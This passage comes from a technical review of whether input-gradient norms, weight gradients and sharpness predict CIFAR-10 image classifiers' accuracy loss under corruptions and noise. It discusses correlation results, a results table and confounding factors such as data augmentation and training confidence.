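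They took the shifted images from CIFAR-10-C and from CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of gradually changing images. Although these benchmarks are varied, the main results seem to be mostly about Gaussian noise. The main correlation analysis uses the noise sequences from CIFAR-10-P, and in a later comparison the paper describes both shifts as built from Gaussian noise. The first-order theory suits this kind of shift best, so the results provide little evidence about fog or contrast.

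Nakai and colleagues also computed τ within groups of runs that differed in only one setting, then averaged over the groups, so that large differences between runs would not dominate the result. The input gradient's average score was −0.03 for the gap between training accuracy and clean test accuracy, so it did not predict that gap. The score was 0.18 for the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and 0.22 for CIFAR-10-P. The input gradient therefore predicted the gap better on shifted images than on clean ones, but even there it ordered only about 60% of pairs correctly.

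The results behind these averages differ greatly between networks. The table gives the ordinary τ for three accuracy gaps on clean images and CIFAR-10-C. It also includes the training loss, where a positive τ means that networks with a lower loss had a smaller gap.

| Network | Predictor | Training to clean | Training to corrupted | Clean to corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | Input gradient | −0.32 | +0.20 | +0.37 |
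| NiN | Training loss | −0.41 | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| ResNet | Input gradient | +0.31 | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| ResNet | Training loss | +0.27 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| Three-layer | Input gradient | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Three-layer | Training loss | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

For NiN, networks with smaller gradients had a larger gap on clean images but a smaller one on corrupted images. For the ResNet, networks with smaller gradients lost less accuracy between training and corrupted images, but more between clean and corrupted images.

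This reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the flatter ResNets were worse. Like relative mCE, the clean-to-corrupted gap can be larger for a network that is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. For example, a network that scores 90% on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones has a larger gap than one that scores 80% and 55%.

Nakai and colleagues also tested whether the predictors could help choose a network. In each of 26 groups of comparable runs, they picked the run with the smallest input gradient and scored its training-to-shifted gap from 0 (the best in the group) to 1 (the worst). The average score was 0.135, compared with 0.394 for a random choice and 0.178 for choosing by accuracy on clean validation images. The 95% intervals overlap (0.09–0.19 for the gradient and 0.11–0.26 for validation accuracy), so it is uncertain whether the gradient is better.

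They warn that a small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy on shifted images. This hardly affects the choice of network here, because the main analysis included only runs with an average training loss of at most 0.01. Every misclassified image adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total loss, so these runs misclassified at most 1.4% of their training images. Among networks with almost perfect training accuracy, the one with the smallest gap nearly always has the highest accuracy on shifted images. The warning matters more for the correlations, which were not limited to low-loss runs.

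### Gradients with respect to the weights

Several other predictors use the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss changes when the weights change and the image stays the same. They include the size of this gradient and how much it varies between batches. Sharpness, a related predictor, measures how much the loss rises after a small change to the weights.

In the one-weight model with loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, the input gradient is $w(wx-y)$ and the weight gradient is $x(wx-y)$. With $w=2$ and $x=y=1$, the input gradient is 2 and the weight gradient is 1. With $w=0.5$, $x=4$ and $y=1$, they are 0.5 and 4. So a network can be insensitive to its input and sensitive to its weights, or the other way round.

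The input gradient and the weight gradient both contain the prediction error $wx-y$, so both shrink as the network fits its training data. This may be why they did about equally well in the CIFAR-10 study. On CIFAR-10-C, the average score within groups was 0.18 for the input gradient, 0.17 for the weight gradient and 0.19 for sharpness. A good result for sharpness or the weight gradient is therefore not evidence for penalising the input gradient.

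### Why the correlation doesn't show that a penalty helps

Many training choices change both the gradient and the accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from Novak and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks that differed in one choice. Four choices each reduced both the Jacobian norm and the gap between training and test accuracy: using correct labels instead of random ones, adding data augmentation, using ReLU instead of an activation function that levels off, and training on small batches instead of the full dataset.

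Suppose data augmentation halves a network's Jacobian norm and raises its accuracy on shifted images from 60% to 75%. A study that mixes networks trained with and without augmentation will find that those with smaller norms tend to be more accurate on shifted images. But halving the norm with a penalty might not raise accuracy by the same 15 points, because augmentation may have helped by teaching the network to recognise objects at new angles, with the smaller norm as a side effect.

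Confidence creates a similar problem, because longer training can shrink the input gradient just by making the network more certain of the training labels. The CIFAR-10 results for NiN and the ResNet fit this explanation, since the training loss and the input gradient have correlations of the same sign with the gaps. In the three-layer network, the input gradient correlated weakly with all three gaps and the training loss with none, so confidence can't explain everything. Nakai and colleagues adjusted their measures of confidence calibration for training loss and training error, but did not adjust the input gradient this way.

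Ng and colleagues acknowledge that varying only a few training settings can create a misleading correlation, and they varied many, including the share of wrong training labels, which they varied in most of their groups of language models to get a wide enough range of accuracy. They say wrong labels also make a model less smooth, so this choice probably strengthened the correlation.

A better test would train networks to the same gradient norm by several methods, such as a penalty, weight decay, data augmentation and longer training, and then compare their accuracy on shifted images. If the norm itself matters, they should do about equally well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar test with small adversarial attacks, and the norm predicted vulnerability whichever training method they used. Hoffman and colleagues' USPS experiment suggests the opposite for a natural shift, since the penalised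 network was flatter than the one with weight decay but less accurate. Nobody seems to have run a matched comparison on common corruptions, although the penalty's opposite effects on noise and fog already show that a smaller norm doesn't help with all of them.
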